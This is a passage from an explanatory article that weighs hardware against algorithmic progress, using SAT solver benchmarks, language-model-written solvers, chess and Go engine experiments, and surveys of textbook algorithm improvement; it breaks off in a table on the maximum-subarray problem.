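Fichte and colleagues took three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019, and ran all six on both a 467-megahertz Pentium III from 1999 and a Xeon server from 2019. They compare finding the old programs to "digging through a burnt library". The source code of one solver, siege, seems to be lost, and only the compiled program survives. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems. The table gives the number solved, and the virtual best rows count every problem that at least one solver in the group solved.

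| Solver | Year | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRASP | 1996 | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 |
| siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| Virtual best, old solvers | | 87 | 124 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 | 2019 | 77 | 195 |
| Virtual best, new solvers | | 124 | 198 |

The new solvers on the old machine did slightly better than the old solvers on the new machine, solving an average of 94 problems against 80. They also won eight of the nine pairings, though one of those was by 77 to 76. The virtual best solvers for the two groups tied at 124 problems.

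Old solvers on the old machine solved 87 problems. Changing only the machine or only the solvers adds 37 problems, while changing both adds 111. The 37 problems beyond the sum of the separate gains, a third of the improvement, come from the interaction between hardware and algorithms. If the machine changes first, hardware gets credit for 37 problems and algorithms for 74, and if the solvers change first, the credit is reversed. The interaction remains when working with ratios, as one would for speed-ups. Each change alone multiplies the count by about 1.43, so both changes would give 177 problems if their effects multiplied, but they give 198.

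Some of this remainder is a side effect of the time limit. A problem might take an old solver 30,000 seconds on the old machine. If the new machine and the new solver are each ten times faster, either one alone needs 3,000 seconds and exceeds the limit, but together they need 300 seconds and succeed. The problem counts towards neither separate gain, even though the two speed-ups multiply exactly. The 37 problems therefore do not prove that new solvers make special use of new machines.

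Fichte and colleagues also tested a set of solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote for a textbook, all in the same style and none optimized for particular hardware. Knuth's plain DPLL solver solved six problems on the old machine and four on the new one, so two decades of faster hardware did not help it. His CDCL solver went from 31 to 98. Adding a preprocessor to DPLL produced the most striking result. It lowered the count from six to four on the old machine but raised it from four to 45 on the new one, so the preprocessor and the faster hardware helped DPLL only in combination.

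### Why the 2019 winner did badly on the old machine

MapleSat19 won the 2019 SAT Race, that year's version of the competition, and it solved the most problems on the new machine. On the old machine, it came last of the three new solvers and solved fewer problems than siege did on the new machine. Fichte and colleagues have no good explanation, but they suspect its data structures, its policies for learning and restarting, and heavy tuning towards modern hardware. Another solver, Lingeling, shows a similar pattern. Its 2019 version solved 70 problems on the old machine, while its 2013 version solved 87.

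Another possibility is that these solvers start slowly. If the new machine was about 20 times faster, which is roughly what Koch and colleagues measured for optimisation software on similar hardware, 900 seconds on the Pentium III equalled only about 45 seconds on the Xeon. Recent competitions allow 5,000 seconds, and developers tune their solvers for that limit. One of MapleSat19's predecessors changed its search strategy only after 2,500 seconds. A solver built for long runs could therefore perform badly on the old machine because it didn't get far enough into its search.

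### Wrong answers and a single set of problems

A more serious flaw in the experiment is that nobody checked the solvers' answers. Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023), in *The SAT Museum*, call the experiment "bogus" for this reason. On one unsatisfiable problem, zChaff reported a solution within a tenth of a second, without making a single guess, and GRASP made the same mistake. They found nine contradictory results for the old solvers on the new machine, not counting problems that only zChaff claimed to solve, and seven for the new solvers on an old Sun computer used as a second reference. They say correcting the errors makes the new solvers look much better, but they give no corrected totals. The tie at 124, and the 37s that follow from it, are therefore less reliable than they look.

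Fichte and colleagues conclude only that algorithms have mattered at least as much as hardware. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*, which they later wrote with a colleague, describes algorithmic progress as dominant. The published counts don't support this stronger claim, although corrected ones might.

The choice of problems probably matters more than the errors. The researchers rejected a collection from the early 1990s because a modern solver finished almost every problem in under a second, and rejected recent competition problems because many were too large for the old machine. They chose problems from competitions in 2009 and 2012, which suit both old and new solvers and so narrow the gap between the two teams. The new solvers on the new machine solved all but two of these problems, which leaves little room to measure further improvement. On harder problems the old solvers do far worse,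 even with good hardware.

### The SAT Museum

By 2019 some prominent researchers, including João Marques-Silva, who had helped write GRASP, were arguing that SAT solving had seen no major breakthrough in close to two decades. To test this claim, Biere and colleagues collected winning solvers from competitions going back to 1992, repaired their code to run on current systems, and ran them all on the same 2016 machines with a limit of 5,000 seconds per problem.

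The slides for Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023), in *The Art of Igniting the SAT Revolution*, a talk on the project, give the counts. Here are some of them for two of the problem sets:

| Solver | 2011 problems solved, out of 300 | 2022 problems solved, out of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| GRASP, 1997 version | 35 | 7 |
| Chaff, 2001 | 103 | 47 |
| SatELite-GTI, 2005 | 156 | 148 |
| MiniSat, 2008 | 193 | 190 |
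| Glucose, 2012 | 213 | 201 |
| MapleSAT, 2016 | 217 | 237 |
| MapleSAT, 2019 | 235 | 245 |
| Kissat, 2020 | 242 | 276 |
| Kissat-MAB, 2021 | 245 | 284 |
| Kissat-MAB-HyWalk, 2022 | 249 | 281 |

SAT solvers kept improving after 2005, but more slowly. On the 2022 problems, the best solvers of 2021 and 2022 solved nearly twice as many as the 2005 winner, SatELite-GTI. The count rose by 101 in the four years from Chaff to SatELite-GTI, and by about 135 in the next 16 or 17. Progress was also uneven, with a jump every three to five years. The winners of 2016, 2017 and 2018 each solved 237. Biere and colleagues credit one jump, in about 2005, to preprocessing, and a later one to a combination of techniques, including local search, which starts with a complete assignment and repairs it bit by bit. Whether any of these counts as a breakthrough is partly a matter of taste. The slower rise may understate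 recent progress, since the problems still unsolved in any year are the hard ones.

The curators acknowledge that they have a stake in the answer, since all of them have entered or organised the competition. Tuning on past competition problems also affects the results. The 2022 winner, whose developers had access to the 2021 problems, beat its predecessor on them by 290 to 284. On the 2022 problems, which neither team had seen, it lost by 281 to 284. Such differences are small next to the gap between 2005 and 2022, but as large as a typical year's progress. Some of the old solvers' failures also have nothing to do with speed. Siege stopped without an answer before time ran out on 102 of the 344 problems from 2022 that it failed to solve.

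Evidence from outside the competition is more mixed. Kochemazov, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, cited by Biere and colleagues, studied programs that find a best solution by calling a SAT solver many times on slightly changed formulas. In these programs, the competition winners from 2016 to 2020 did no better than MiniSat, except on two families of problems. Grace's 2013 report, which also draws on SAT competitions, predates both results.

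Extra hardware still helps somewhat. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a research group's account of the latest competition, reports that the winner of the main track, which runs each solver on a single core for up to 5,000 seconds, solved 276 problems. The group's own parallel solver solved 300 with 32 cores and 1,000 seconds, and 301 with 800 cores and 200 seconds. The 800-core run used up to five times as much processor time as the 32-core run to solve one more problem, though it also gave answers much sooner.

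### Solvers written by language models

SAT suits AI-written programs unusually well because a computer can check the answers. If a solver reports a solution, the checker substitutes the values into the formula. If the solver reports that there is none, it has to supply a proof, which a small, formally verified program can check. A language model can therefore rewrite a solver freely, and the checks will catch the kind of mistake that zChaff made. Researchers who use AI systems to improve AI training have no such exact test.

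Early attempts changed only small parts of a solver. *AutoSAT* (Sun, Ye and colleagues, 2026) let a language model rewrite some of the rules that guide the search. The resulting solver beat MiniSat on 12 of 19 sets of problems, but beat Kissat, a much stronger solver, on only four.

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, went much further with a system called SATLUTION. It started with the code of five solvers from the 2024 competition. In each cycle, one Claude model planned a change and another made it anywhere in the code, and the system then checked the new solver and timed it on the 400 problems from 2024. After 70 cycles, the team tried its best solvers on the 2025 problems, which had played no part in the process:

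| Solver | 2025 problems solved |
|---|---|
| SATLUTION's three best | 347, 345 and 344 |
| 2025 winner, AE-Kissat-MAB | 334 |
| 2025 runner-up, kissat-public | 331 |

SATLUTION's margin over the winner is 13 problems, or about 4%. Yu and colleagues obtained all these counts on their own machines, which were faster than the competition's. The official totals were 327 for the winner and 321 for the runner-up, so comparing SATLUTION's 347 with 327 would overstate its lead. Yu and colleagues describe both rivals as human-designed, but the developers of the winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, had used language models to optimise an existing solver. SATLUTION's lead over human work is therefore better measured against the runner-up, which it beat by 16 problems.

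People still did a good deal of the work. Yu and colleagues wrote the tests and the rules for what the models could change. In an early trial of 20 cycles without those rules, seven cycles failed and eight more produced a much slower solver. Each round of timing also took about an hour on 800 processor nodes, so 70 rounds come to roughly 56,000 node-hours. Faster machines thus contributed to an improvement that would look purely algorithmic in a comparison on fixed hardware.

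Another approach is to replace the general solver with specialised ones. In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to write new solvers for each of 189 families of formulas, grouped by origin. One family encodes the question of whether a given number of rooks can stand on a chessboard without attacking each other. A general solver processes such a formula only as thousands of clauses. The specialised solver detects the chessboard structure, finds that there are more rooks than rows, and immediately reports that the placement is impossible.

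Green and colleagues gave the AI model 80% of the formulas in each family and tested its solvers on the rest. They compared these solvers with whichever of the last four competition winners had done best on the formulas given to the model. The new solvers were better on 121 of the 189 families. The average improvement was a factor of 12, or 5 with the time for checking answers included. These are ratios of penalised scores, in which an unsolved formula counts as twice the time limit, so they aren't pure speed-ups. On average, a solver took an hour and a half to produce and cost $37.

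Hardly any of this came from new algorithms. Green and colleagues found that the model had picked suitable methods from the existing literature and written efficient code for them. Similarly, CPLEX became ten times faster with its 1998 release by using decades of neglected theory. In the past, few developers would maintain a technique that helped with only one kind of formula, but at $37 it can be worth writing a whole solver for that kind.

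A general solver assembled from more than a hundred early versions of these specialists won what Green and colleagues call the SAT track of the 2026 competition. They probably mean the ranking on satisfiable formulas, since they list a different program, satsuma-iter+kissat, as the overall winner. Comparing human and AI work should become easier, because the SAT Competition now puts AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers in separate categories and bars them from the regular prizes, according to its *Competition Tracks*.

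In Green and colleagues' simulations, writing a specialist solver was the best choice for most families of formulas only when there were more than about 2,000 formulas to solve. They also tried specialists in five real systems, including tools for checking software and installing packages. On new tasks, the specialists beat the existing solvers in two of the five.

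## Chess and Go programs

Researchers can compare chess and Go programs by having them play each other, on equal or unequal computers, and using a rating system to turn the results into a number. They can't measure the time to a correct answer, because these programs don't work towards one. Chess records of this kind go back to the 1950s, so they cover more of the history of computing than the solver studies do.

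### Elo ratings

The Elo system predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. A player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score per game of

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, 200 points gives 76% and 400 points gives 91%.

Only differences between ratings matter, so a rating depends on the pool of opponents. Garry Kasparov's best rating among human players was 2,851. Most computer ratings come from games between computers, so a program rated 2,850 on one of those lists is not necessarily as strong as a person rated 2,850.

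### Tree search with an evaluation function

A traditional chess program has an evaluation function that scores any position. A simple one counts a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, and subtracts the opponent's total. The program looks ahead through a tree of possible moves and replies and applies the function to the positions at the ends of the branches.

Suppose White has two possible moves. Black has two replies to the first, which lead to scores of +1 and +3 for White. Black would pick the reply that leads to +1, so the first move is worth +1. The program then finds a reply to the second move that leads to −2. It can drop the second move without looking at Black's other replies, because the first move is already better for White. Programmers call this shortcut alpha-beta pruning.

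Thompson, Ge and Manso point out in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) that with ten possible moves at every turn, an exhaustive search evaluates 10,000 positions to look four turns ahead and a million to look six ahead. If the program always examines the best moves first, alpha-beta pruning cuts these numbers to about 200 and 2,000. Pruning reduces the work by a factor of 50 at the smaller depth and 500 at the larger one, so the same algorithm gives a larger gain on a faster machine, which can search deeper.

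Pruning slows the growth but doesn't stop it. Grace cites an estimate that a chess program needs about six times the speed to search one level deeper. In the 1970s Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle, had versions of it that searched to different depths play each other. Each extra level added about 200 rating points between 1,400 and 2,000, and less above that. Together, these figures imply that doubling the speed adds just under 80 points in the lower range.

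The gains probably shrink because each extra turn of search changes fewer decisions. A program that looks three turns ahead will often miss the loss of a piece on the fourth, while one that looks twenty ahead already finds a good move in most positions. Programs also can't improve beyond perfect play, and as two programs approach it, more of their games end in draws, which brings their ratings closer together.

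### A modern engine at 1990s speeds

Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, tested how well Stockfish 8, a modern free chess engine with a hand-written evaluation function, would have played on old computers. Hippke limited the number of positions it could search and used published benchmarks to match each limit to an older processor. At the speed of a 1997 PC, Stockfish 8 played at an Elo rating of about 3,000. It reached Kasparov's level at the speed of a 100-megahertz 486, a processor from 1994. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, was a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips. Hippke estimated the largest gap between Stockfish 8 and the PC programs of the past at slightly more than ten years, or two to three orders of magnitude in compute.

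A year later Hippke published the data behind a repeat of the experiment in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021). Stockfish 8 played a copy of itself that had half as much time, then the slower copy played one with half as much again, and so on through twelve halvings. Here is every fourth step, so each row has a sixteenth of the compute of the row above:

| Positions searched per move | Rating | Points lost |
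|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3,302 | |
| 1.1 million | 3,205 | 97 |
| 68,000 | 2,802 | 403 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 | 899 |

The engine lost 14 points from the first halving and 335 from the last. The shape of the curve varies between engines. In a similar test, Houdini 3 still gained 70 points from a doubling at about 4 million positions a move, where Stockfish 8 gained only 20 to 30.

When Hippke repeated the analysis with measured search speeds instead of general processor ratings, the date at which Stockfish 8 would have reached Kasparov's level moved from 1994 to 1997. PC programs of the time reached that level in about 2006, so the gap was still around ten years. Neither estimate for Stockfish 8 is firm, because both depend on how much time the engine has per move. By Hippke's figures, it must search about 80,000 positions per move to match Kasparov's rating. A 75-megahertz Pentium from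 1995 could do this in 13 seconds and a 386 from 1989 in 80 seconds, while championship games allow about three minutes per move.

A rough check supports the gap in compute. According to Hippke, the first PC program to pass the human champions was Shredder 9 in 2005, on a 1,200-megahertz Athlon. On that machine, Stockfish 8 would search perhaps 400,000 positions a second, or 72 million in three minutes. It needs only 80,000 to reach the same level, so the gap is a factor of about 900, though this estimate compares ratings from different lists.

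### An old engine on new hardware

In 2021, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, offered up to $10,000 for an experiment to measure how much of this progress would have happened without faster computers. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* separates three factors: better software, bigger computers, and software that suits bigger computers. The experiment has two matches. The first runs the old engine on old hardware and finds how little compute the new engine needs to beat it. The second runs the new engine on new hardware and finds how much compute the old engine needs to keep up. If the new engine needed a hundredth of the old engine's compute in the first match, and the old engine needed 10,000 times the new engine's compute in the second, software would have become 100 times more efficient at the old engine's level of play and gained another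 factor of 100 by adapting to bigger computers.

Hippke's Stockfish 8 tests resemble the first match. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) describes the second, in which Hippke ran Rebel 6, a strong program of the 1990s, against a current Stockfish on a modern computer. Rebel lost all 1,000 games. This result sets a lower limit on the difference in strength but doesn't provide an estimate of it, much as no speed-up can be calculated when a SAT solver runs out of time.

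Hippke then compared two engines over a shorter interval, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. The old version needed about 32 times as much compute to match the new one. Over the same eight years, good desktop processors became about eight times as fast. Software therefore contributed five doublings and hardware three, so algorithms account for 63% of the combined gain, measured in doublings.

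Hippke divided the credit by rating points instead. Eight times the compute gained Stockfish 3 about 189 points. The total difference between the versions was 631 points in the Stockfish team's own tests but only 379 on a list that includes many other engines, so compute explains 30% of the progress by the first measure and 50% by the second. The 50% figure looks more plausible, because the two remaining doublings would then have to add only 190 points. If the difference were 631 points, they would have to add 442, far more than two doublings normally add at that level.

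The split between hardware and software depends on the level of play. In Hippke's table, a 50-point improvement near 3,300 takes about six times the compute, or two and a half doublings. Near 2,000, it takes less than 20% more compute. At Kasparov's level, faster machines could replace better software after a wait of about ten years. At today's level they probably couldn't at any realistic price, because an old engine gains so little from each further doubling. A forecaster who asks when a fixed ability becomes affordable will therefore give more credit to hardware than one who asks what made the best current play possible.

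### Objections to the chess experiments

Hippke gave Stockfish 8 the same amount of memory at every speed, although old computers had much less. The engine uses memory mainly to store positions it has already examined. Hippke replies that the amount changes the result by only a few points, and that Stockfish's usual 128 megabytes was possible, if uncommon, on machines of the 486 era. That answers the objection for a well-equipped PC of the mid-1990s, but not for a typical one or for anything much older. Hippke also had to use versions of Stockfish rebuilt for processors with fewer instructions. A programmer who tuned the engine for such a machine might have made it several times faster.

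Stored knowledge is a smaller problem. Endgame tables list the correct result for every position with few pieces left, and the largest take up 140 terabytes. The tests used neither these tables nor libraries of opening moves. Hippke estimates that the tables add about 50 points and that the opening libraries add little.

Self-play is a more serious concern. The difference between 631 and 379 points shows how much tests between versions of one engine can exaggerate progress, probably because the versions share weaknesses, so a small advantage decides more games. Hippke's table also comes from self-play, so the true loss from each halving is likely to be smaller. If so, Stockfish 8 would have been even stronger on old hardware.

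Hippke also mistakenly called Stockfish 8 the strongest engine of 2020, and a reader pointed out that it came out in 2016. The correction doesn't change the gap in compute, but it raises the rate of progress. A hundredfold gain from Shredder in 2005 works out to 52% a year by 2016, rather than 36% a year by 2020. Stockfish 11, the current version when Hippke first wrote, was about 150 points stronger than Stockfish 8.

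### How much computing power explains

Thompson and colleagues fitted a line relating the ratings of 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019 to the computing power each one used. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more rating points, and computing power explained 88% of the variation in ratings. For 104 Go results since 1990, they found a similar gain of 246 points per tenfold increase, but computing power explained only 49% of the variation.

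Computers and algorithms both improved over the period, so the 88% of variation explained by computing power is not the share of progress that faster machines would have produced alone. A line fitted to computing power also captures the effect of any other improvement that kept pace with it. If programmers had made chess software exactly twice as efficient each time machines doubled in speed, computing power would explain 100% of the variation, but half the progress would still come from software.

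Thompson and colleagues argue that the relationship is causal, since engineers in these fields run experiments with more compute and owners pay heavily for it. They concede that chess since 1997 may be an exception, because spending on chess hardware fell after Deep Blue. They also say their result includes the algorithm changes needed to use more computing power, which make up much of what the other studies count as software.

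Experiments with a fixed program suggest that faster computers could account for most of the progress in the early decades, but much less of it recently. Ken Thompson's tests of Belle imply a gain of about 260 points per tenfold increase in speed between ratings of 1,400 and 2,000, which is close to the historical average. At the top of Hippke's table, Stockfish 8 gained only about 80 points per tenfold increase.

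Grace estimates that hardware contributed about half of the progress in both games, with wide uncertainty. The Swedish Chess Computer Association's rating list shows why historical records can't determine hardware's share precisely. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds steady progress at the top of that list from 1984 to 2018, except for a jump in 2008 equal to about four years of progress. That year the association moved to much faster computers, just as a new version of the engine Rybka took the lead. Grace reports that the average program on the list gained 120 points at the time, so both changes probably contributed to the jump.

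### Random playouts in Go

For decades, the approach used in chess worked poorly in Go. After one move by each player, there are 400 possible positions in chess and about 130,000 in Go. An evaluation function is also hard to write for Go, because stone counts poorly predict who will surround more territory.

In 2006 programmers found a way for Go programs to choose moves without an evaluation function. Their method, Monte Carlo tree search, estimates a move's value by playing many games from that point to the end with largely random moves. If White wins 60 of 100 such playouts after one move and 45 of 100 after another, the program runs more of the next playouts from the first move, but still runs some from the second in case its early results were unlucky. The search gradually becomes deepest along the most promising lines. Programs using this method soon reached advanced amateur level on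 a small 9-by-9 board.

More computing power helped these Go programs much as it helped chess engines. Grace reports gains of roughly 100 points for each doubling of playouts, with smaller gains as the number of playouts rose. Better software could replace much of that computing power. In a 2008 comparison, the leading program, MoGo, needed 64 playouts to play about as well as a weaker program, FatMan, did with 1,024, though each MoGo playout may have taken more computation. MoGo's developers moved it to a supercomputer that year instead of using the improvement to save money, and Thompson and colleagues found that the cost of Go hardware peaked in 2008.

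### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, 4–1 in 2016. It guided its search with neural networks first trained on human games. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero followed in 2017. They started from random play and learned only from games against themselves. AlphaZero learned chess as well as Go.

AlphaZero's network produces two outputs for a position. The policy gives each move a probability of being worth exploring, and the value estimates who will win, so random playouts are no longer necessary. At each step the search follows the move with the highest total of

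V + c × P × √N ÷ (1 + n)

Here V is the move's average result so far, P is its probability from the policy, N is the number of searches through the current position, n is how many of those went to this move, and c is a constant. If c is 1.1 and one move has had 80 of 100 searches, with V at 0.6 and P at 0.5, its total is 0.67. A second move has had the other 20 searches, with V at 0.5 and P at 0.4, and its total is 0.71. The program searches the second move next, even though that move's results so far are worse, because it has explored that move less.

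Training uses the search results to improve the network. The network's policy output learns to predict which moves the search favours, and its value output learns to predict who wins. The improved network then guides the search in the next games. This training took a very large amount of compute. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that AlphaZero's main Go run used the equivalent of about 41 years on one TPU, Google's AI chip. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's version of the same approach, used the equivalent of about 74 years on one V100, an Nvidia GPU.

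### KataGo's fiftyfold saving

Wu's program KataGo passed ELF's strength after 19 days on about 27 V100s, or 1.4 GPU-years, roughly a fiftieth of ELF's total GPU time. Wu also compared the number of network evaluations in the two runs, weighted by network size, and again found a factor of about 50. In a 400-game match against ELF with equal numbers of searches, KataGo won 239 games.

The savings came from many small changes. AlphaZero searches every move of its training games to a similar depth, but the policy learns from deep searches, while the value learns from each game's result and so needs many games. KataGo at first ran a full search of 600 playouts on a quarter of its moves and a quick one of 100 on the rest, and later raised both playout counts. Its network also learned to predict who would own each point of the board at the end, because the final territory helps show where a game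 went wrong and the result alone does not.

To estimate the contribution of each change, Wu ran training for about two days with one of them missing and measured how much longer it took to reach the same strength:

| Change left out | Training time multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Mixture of full and quick searches | 1.37 |
| Forced exploration, with the extra searches removed from the training data | 1.25 |
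| Information from the whole board inside the network | 1.60 |
| Prediction of the opponent's reply | 1.30 |
| Prediction of territory and score | 1.65 |
| Inputs and shortcuts specific to Go | 1.55 |

The product is only 9.1, leaving a factor of more than five unexplained. Wu suspects that the true product is higher, because several changes helped more as training went on, and that differences in infrastructure account for some of the rest. KataGo also began with a small network that needed about 1/24 as much computation per evaluation as the final one.

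KataGo's efficiency gain also depends on which program it is compared with. ELF used 2,000 GPUs at once to finish training in two weeks, and running so many together wastes some of their work. Leela Zero, a volunteer project that trained over several years, wasted less, and KataGo was only about ten times as efficient as Leela Zero. The factor of 50 is a fair measure of the saving over ELF, but part of it comes from the waste in running so many GPUs at once.

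KataGo's total training compute grew large despite its more efficient training. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), a study of how to attack the program, puts the first run at 513 V100 GPU-days and the training behind its latest networks at the equivalent of more than 15,000. That increase of about 29 times offset more than half of the fiftyfold saving on a logarithmic scale.

### Chess engines that learn their evaluation

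AlphaZero's success against Stockfish in 2017 led volunteers to build an open version, Leela Chess Zero. Leela examines far fewer positions than a traditional engine but evaluates each one with a large neural network, usually on a GPU. It does less well on slow machines. Hippke estimated that it could reach a rating of about 3,000 on a 200-megahertz Pentium, but Stockfish 8 needed half as much compute to reach the same level.

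In August 2020 Stockfish added a neural network designed for ordinary processors. The method is called NNUE, short for "efficiently updatable neural network". Because a position changes little from one move to the next, the engine can update the network's first layer by subtracting the contribution of the piece's old square and adding that of the new one, instead of recalculating the whole layer. Stockfish could therefore keep its fast alpha-beta search and replace only the evaluation function. Stockfish 16.1 removed the hand-written evaluation completely.

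The network's ability to evaluate positions comes from compute used before play begins. The Stockfish team trained version 18 on more than 100 billion positions with evaluations from Leela, which itself learned through self-play on GPUs. A test that runs the old and new Stockfish on the same PC leaves out this training compute. Hippke's factor of 32 between Stockfish 3 and 13 has the same flaw, because only the newer version used a neural network. It measures the reduction in compute during play, and part of that reduction comes from moving computation from the user's computer to the developers'. Christiano had asked for tests that exclude knowledge learned with more compute than the old engine's developers could have afforded.

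Hand-written engines also benefit from compute used during development, though less directly. Stockfish's developers run thousands of quick games to decide whether to keep a change, and volunteers have long donated processor time for this. Part of even Stockfish 8's strength therefore came from machines that no one had in 1997. Running its finished code on a 1997 computer would not require repeating the research or the testing.

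A reader of Christiano's post took the objection further and argued that the recent gains in Go came mainly from hardware that made neural networks practical. KataGo can play at a strong amateur level with a single playout per move, which older programs couldn't match even on large clusters. Christiano replied that progress in traditional engines is still evidence of how much research effort improves software in general. Both points can hold, since the old chess results are evidence about the returns to programming effort but a poor guide to the total compute behind a modern engine.

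Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, shows how compute during training and compute during play combine. Braun trained a small AlphaZero-style network from scratch in two and a half days on eight GPUs, then tested it with different amounts of search. The ratings come from matches against Stockfish 13 with fixed limits on its search:

| Searches per move | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 1,658 |
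| 100 | 2,456 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 |

The last three tenfold increases in search added 469, 189 and 137 points. Returns to search still diminished with learned evaluation, although some of the decline may come from running several searches in parallel at the higher settings. Training took about 100 billion searches, roughly the number needed to play a million moves at the deepest setting. That much training is worthwhile for an engine that millions of people use, but not for playing a single game.

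### Engine results in 2025 and 2026

Stockfish remains the strongest chess engine in competition. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports on the Top Chess Engine Championship, the main contest for chess programs. Stockfish beat Leela 57.5–42.5 in the 2025 final and a newcomer, Reckless, 59–41 in the final that ended in April 2026. The second score corresponds to a lead of about 63 Elo points. Only 36 of the 100 games against Reckless were draws, compared with 75 when Stockfish 8 won in 2016. The organisers now start games from openings that favour one side, so the drop in draws doesn't show that the engines have moved further from perfect play.

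Stockfish is still getting measurably stronger with new versions. According to the Stockfish team, version 17.1, released in 2025, was up to 20 Elo points stronger than version 17. Version 18, released in January 2026, gained up to 46 points over version 17, and version 19, released later that year, gained up to 44 points over version 18. These figures come from self-play, so the gains against other engines are probably smaller.

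The Stockfish team estimates that version 17 can analyse games at least six times as fast as version 14 with about the same quality, which is a more useful figure for compute. The two versions came out about three years apart, so the gain during play was more than 75% a year. The estimate leaves out the compute used to produce Leela's data, which the team calls essential for training its networks.

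## Integer factoring and a survey of 113 algorithm families

Researchers study solvers and chess engines partly because they have improved so much, so they may not be representative of algorithms in general. Two broader studies give a better idea of what is typical, though their findings on how smoothly algorithms improve seem to conflict. One of them also covers factoring large numbers, a field with records going back decades and two new ones in September 2026.

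### Six domains in 2013

Grace gathered existing data on SAT solvers, chess and Go, factoring, physics simulations, optimisation software and machine learning. The data came from competition results, rating lists, tables of records and other people's charts. Grace called the study "a collection of first glances".

Its main finding is that gains from algorithms were 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms would account for a third to a half of all progress. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeats the estimate, but with low confidence.

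The range is an overall impression, and some of the domains Grace studied fall outside it. If hardware doubles in speed every two years, the gains of 5 to 15% a year in SAT competitions are 14 to 40% as large as the hardware gain. For integer programming solvers that double in speed every year, the gain is 200% as large.

The physics data are the weakest. They come from a 2004 report that was apparently written to win support for large simulations, so its examples probably show unusually fast progress. According to the report, better hardware made simulations of simplified magnet models a thousand times faster between 1970 and 1995, and better algorithms made them another ten million times faster.

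In machine learning, most of the available figures were accuracy percentages, which are hard to compare with hardware gains. For example, programs that work out the grammar of a sentence improved from 90% accuracy in 1992 to 93.2% in 2008, or about a third fewer errors, though the tests were not strictly comparable.

Grace also found that progress was mostly incremental. Gains varied from year to year but were rarely zero, and over several years the curves were fairly smooth. This mattered to Grace because large jumps would make it easier for one AI developer to get far ahead of the rest.

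### A survey of textbook algorithms

Sherry and Thompson chose their cases more systematically. They used the courses of 20 leading universities to pick 11 areas of computer science, then took one textbook per area for each decade since the 1960s, where one existed. They found 113 algorithm families (groups of algorithms for the same problem) in the 57 textbooks and used 1,137 research papers to trace the families' histories.

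They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if it had a better growth rate, meaning that the number of operations in the worst case rises more slowly with the problem size n. Going from n² to n log n counts. Halving the number of operations at every size does not. For each family they calculated

yearly improvement = (old operations ÷ new operations)^(1/t) − 1

where t is the number of years. A thousandfold gain over 40 years, for example, comes to 19% a year.

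The famous cases of rapid progress are not typical, since just under half of the families showed little or no improvement, even on large problems. At the other extreme, 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. In these families, the first algorithm typically took exponential time, so each extra item multiplied the work, while a later one took time that grew only as a fixed power of the number of items.

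In 19% of the families, there was little room to improve because the first known algorithm already needed about n log n operations or fewer. Researchers improved 34% of the families then known in the 1970s, and a smaller share in later decades. Sherry and Thompson suggest that some algorithms had reached the theoretical optimum, that the easy discoveries were gone, or that researchers had turned to approximate methods.

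But programs for a family with no improvement in this survey may still have become much faster. Sherry and Thompson left out approximate methods, savings in memory and programs that spread the same work over more processors. They also counted a change from one exponential algorithm to another as zero, because large problems remain impractical to solve in the worst case. By that rule, the switch from DPLL to clause learning in SAT solvers would count as no improvement, although it made many industrial problems solvable.

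These rules also explain why Sherry and Thompson found large, infrequent jumps where Grace found smooth curves. A growth rate changes only when somebody finds a fundamentally better algorithm, which happened an average of 1.44 times per family after the first algorithm. A competition score or a record also reflects tuning, better code and more computing power, which arrive more steadily.

### How the gain depends on problem size

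The survey's answer to whether algorithms beat hardware changes with the size of the problem:

| Problem size | Median yearly improvement | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

The median family beat hardware only for problems with more than about a trillion items.

One family shows the same effect as the sorting example, but on a much larger scale. Suppose a shop's profits over six days are +3, −5, +4, −1, +6 and −8, and the owner wants the run of consecutive days with the highest total. The best run is days three to five, which total 9. For n days, the obvious method adds up every run from scratch, which takes on the order of n³ operations. Ulf Grenander, who posed the problem in 1977, soon found a method that takes about n², and Michael Shamos found one that takes about n log n.

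In 1982 Jay Kadane needed only a single pass through the list. The method keeps a running total, resets it to zero whenever it becomes negative, and remembers the highest value so far. In the example the total goes 3, 0, 4, 3, 9, 1. Ignoring constant multipliers, the methods need this many operations:

| Method | 1,000 days | 1 million days |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious method, n³ | 1 billion | 10¹⁸ |
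| Grenander, n² | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| Shamos, n log₂ n | 10,000 | 20 million |
| Kadane, n | 1,000 | 1 million |

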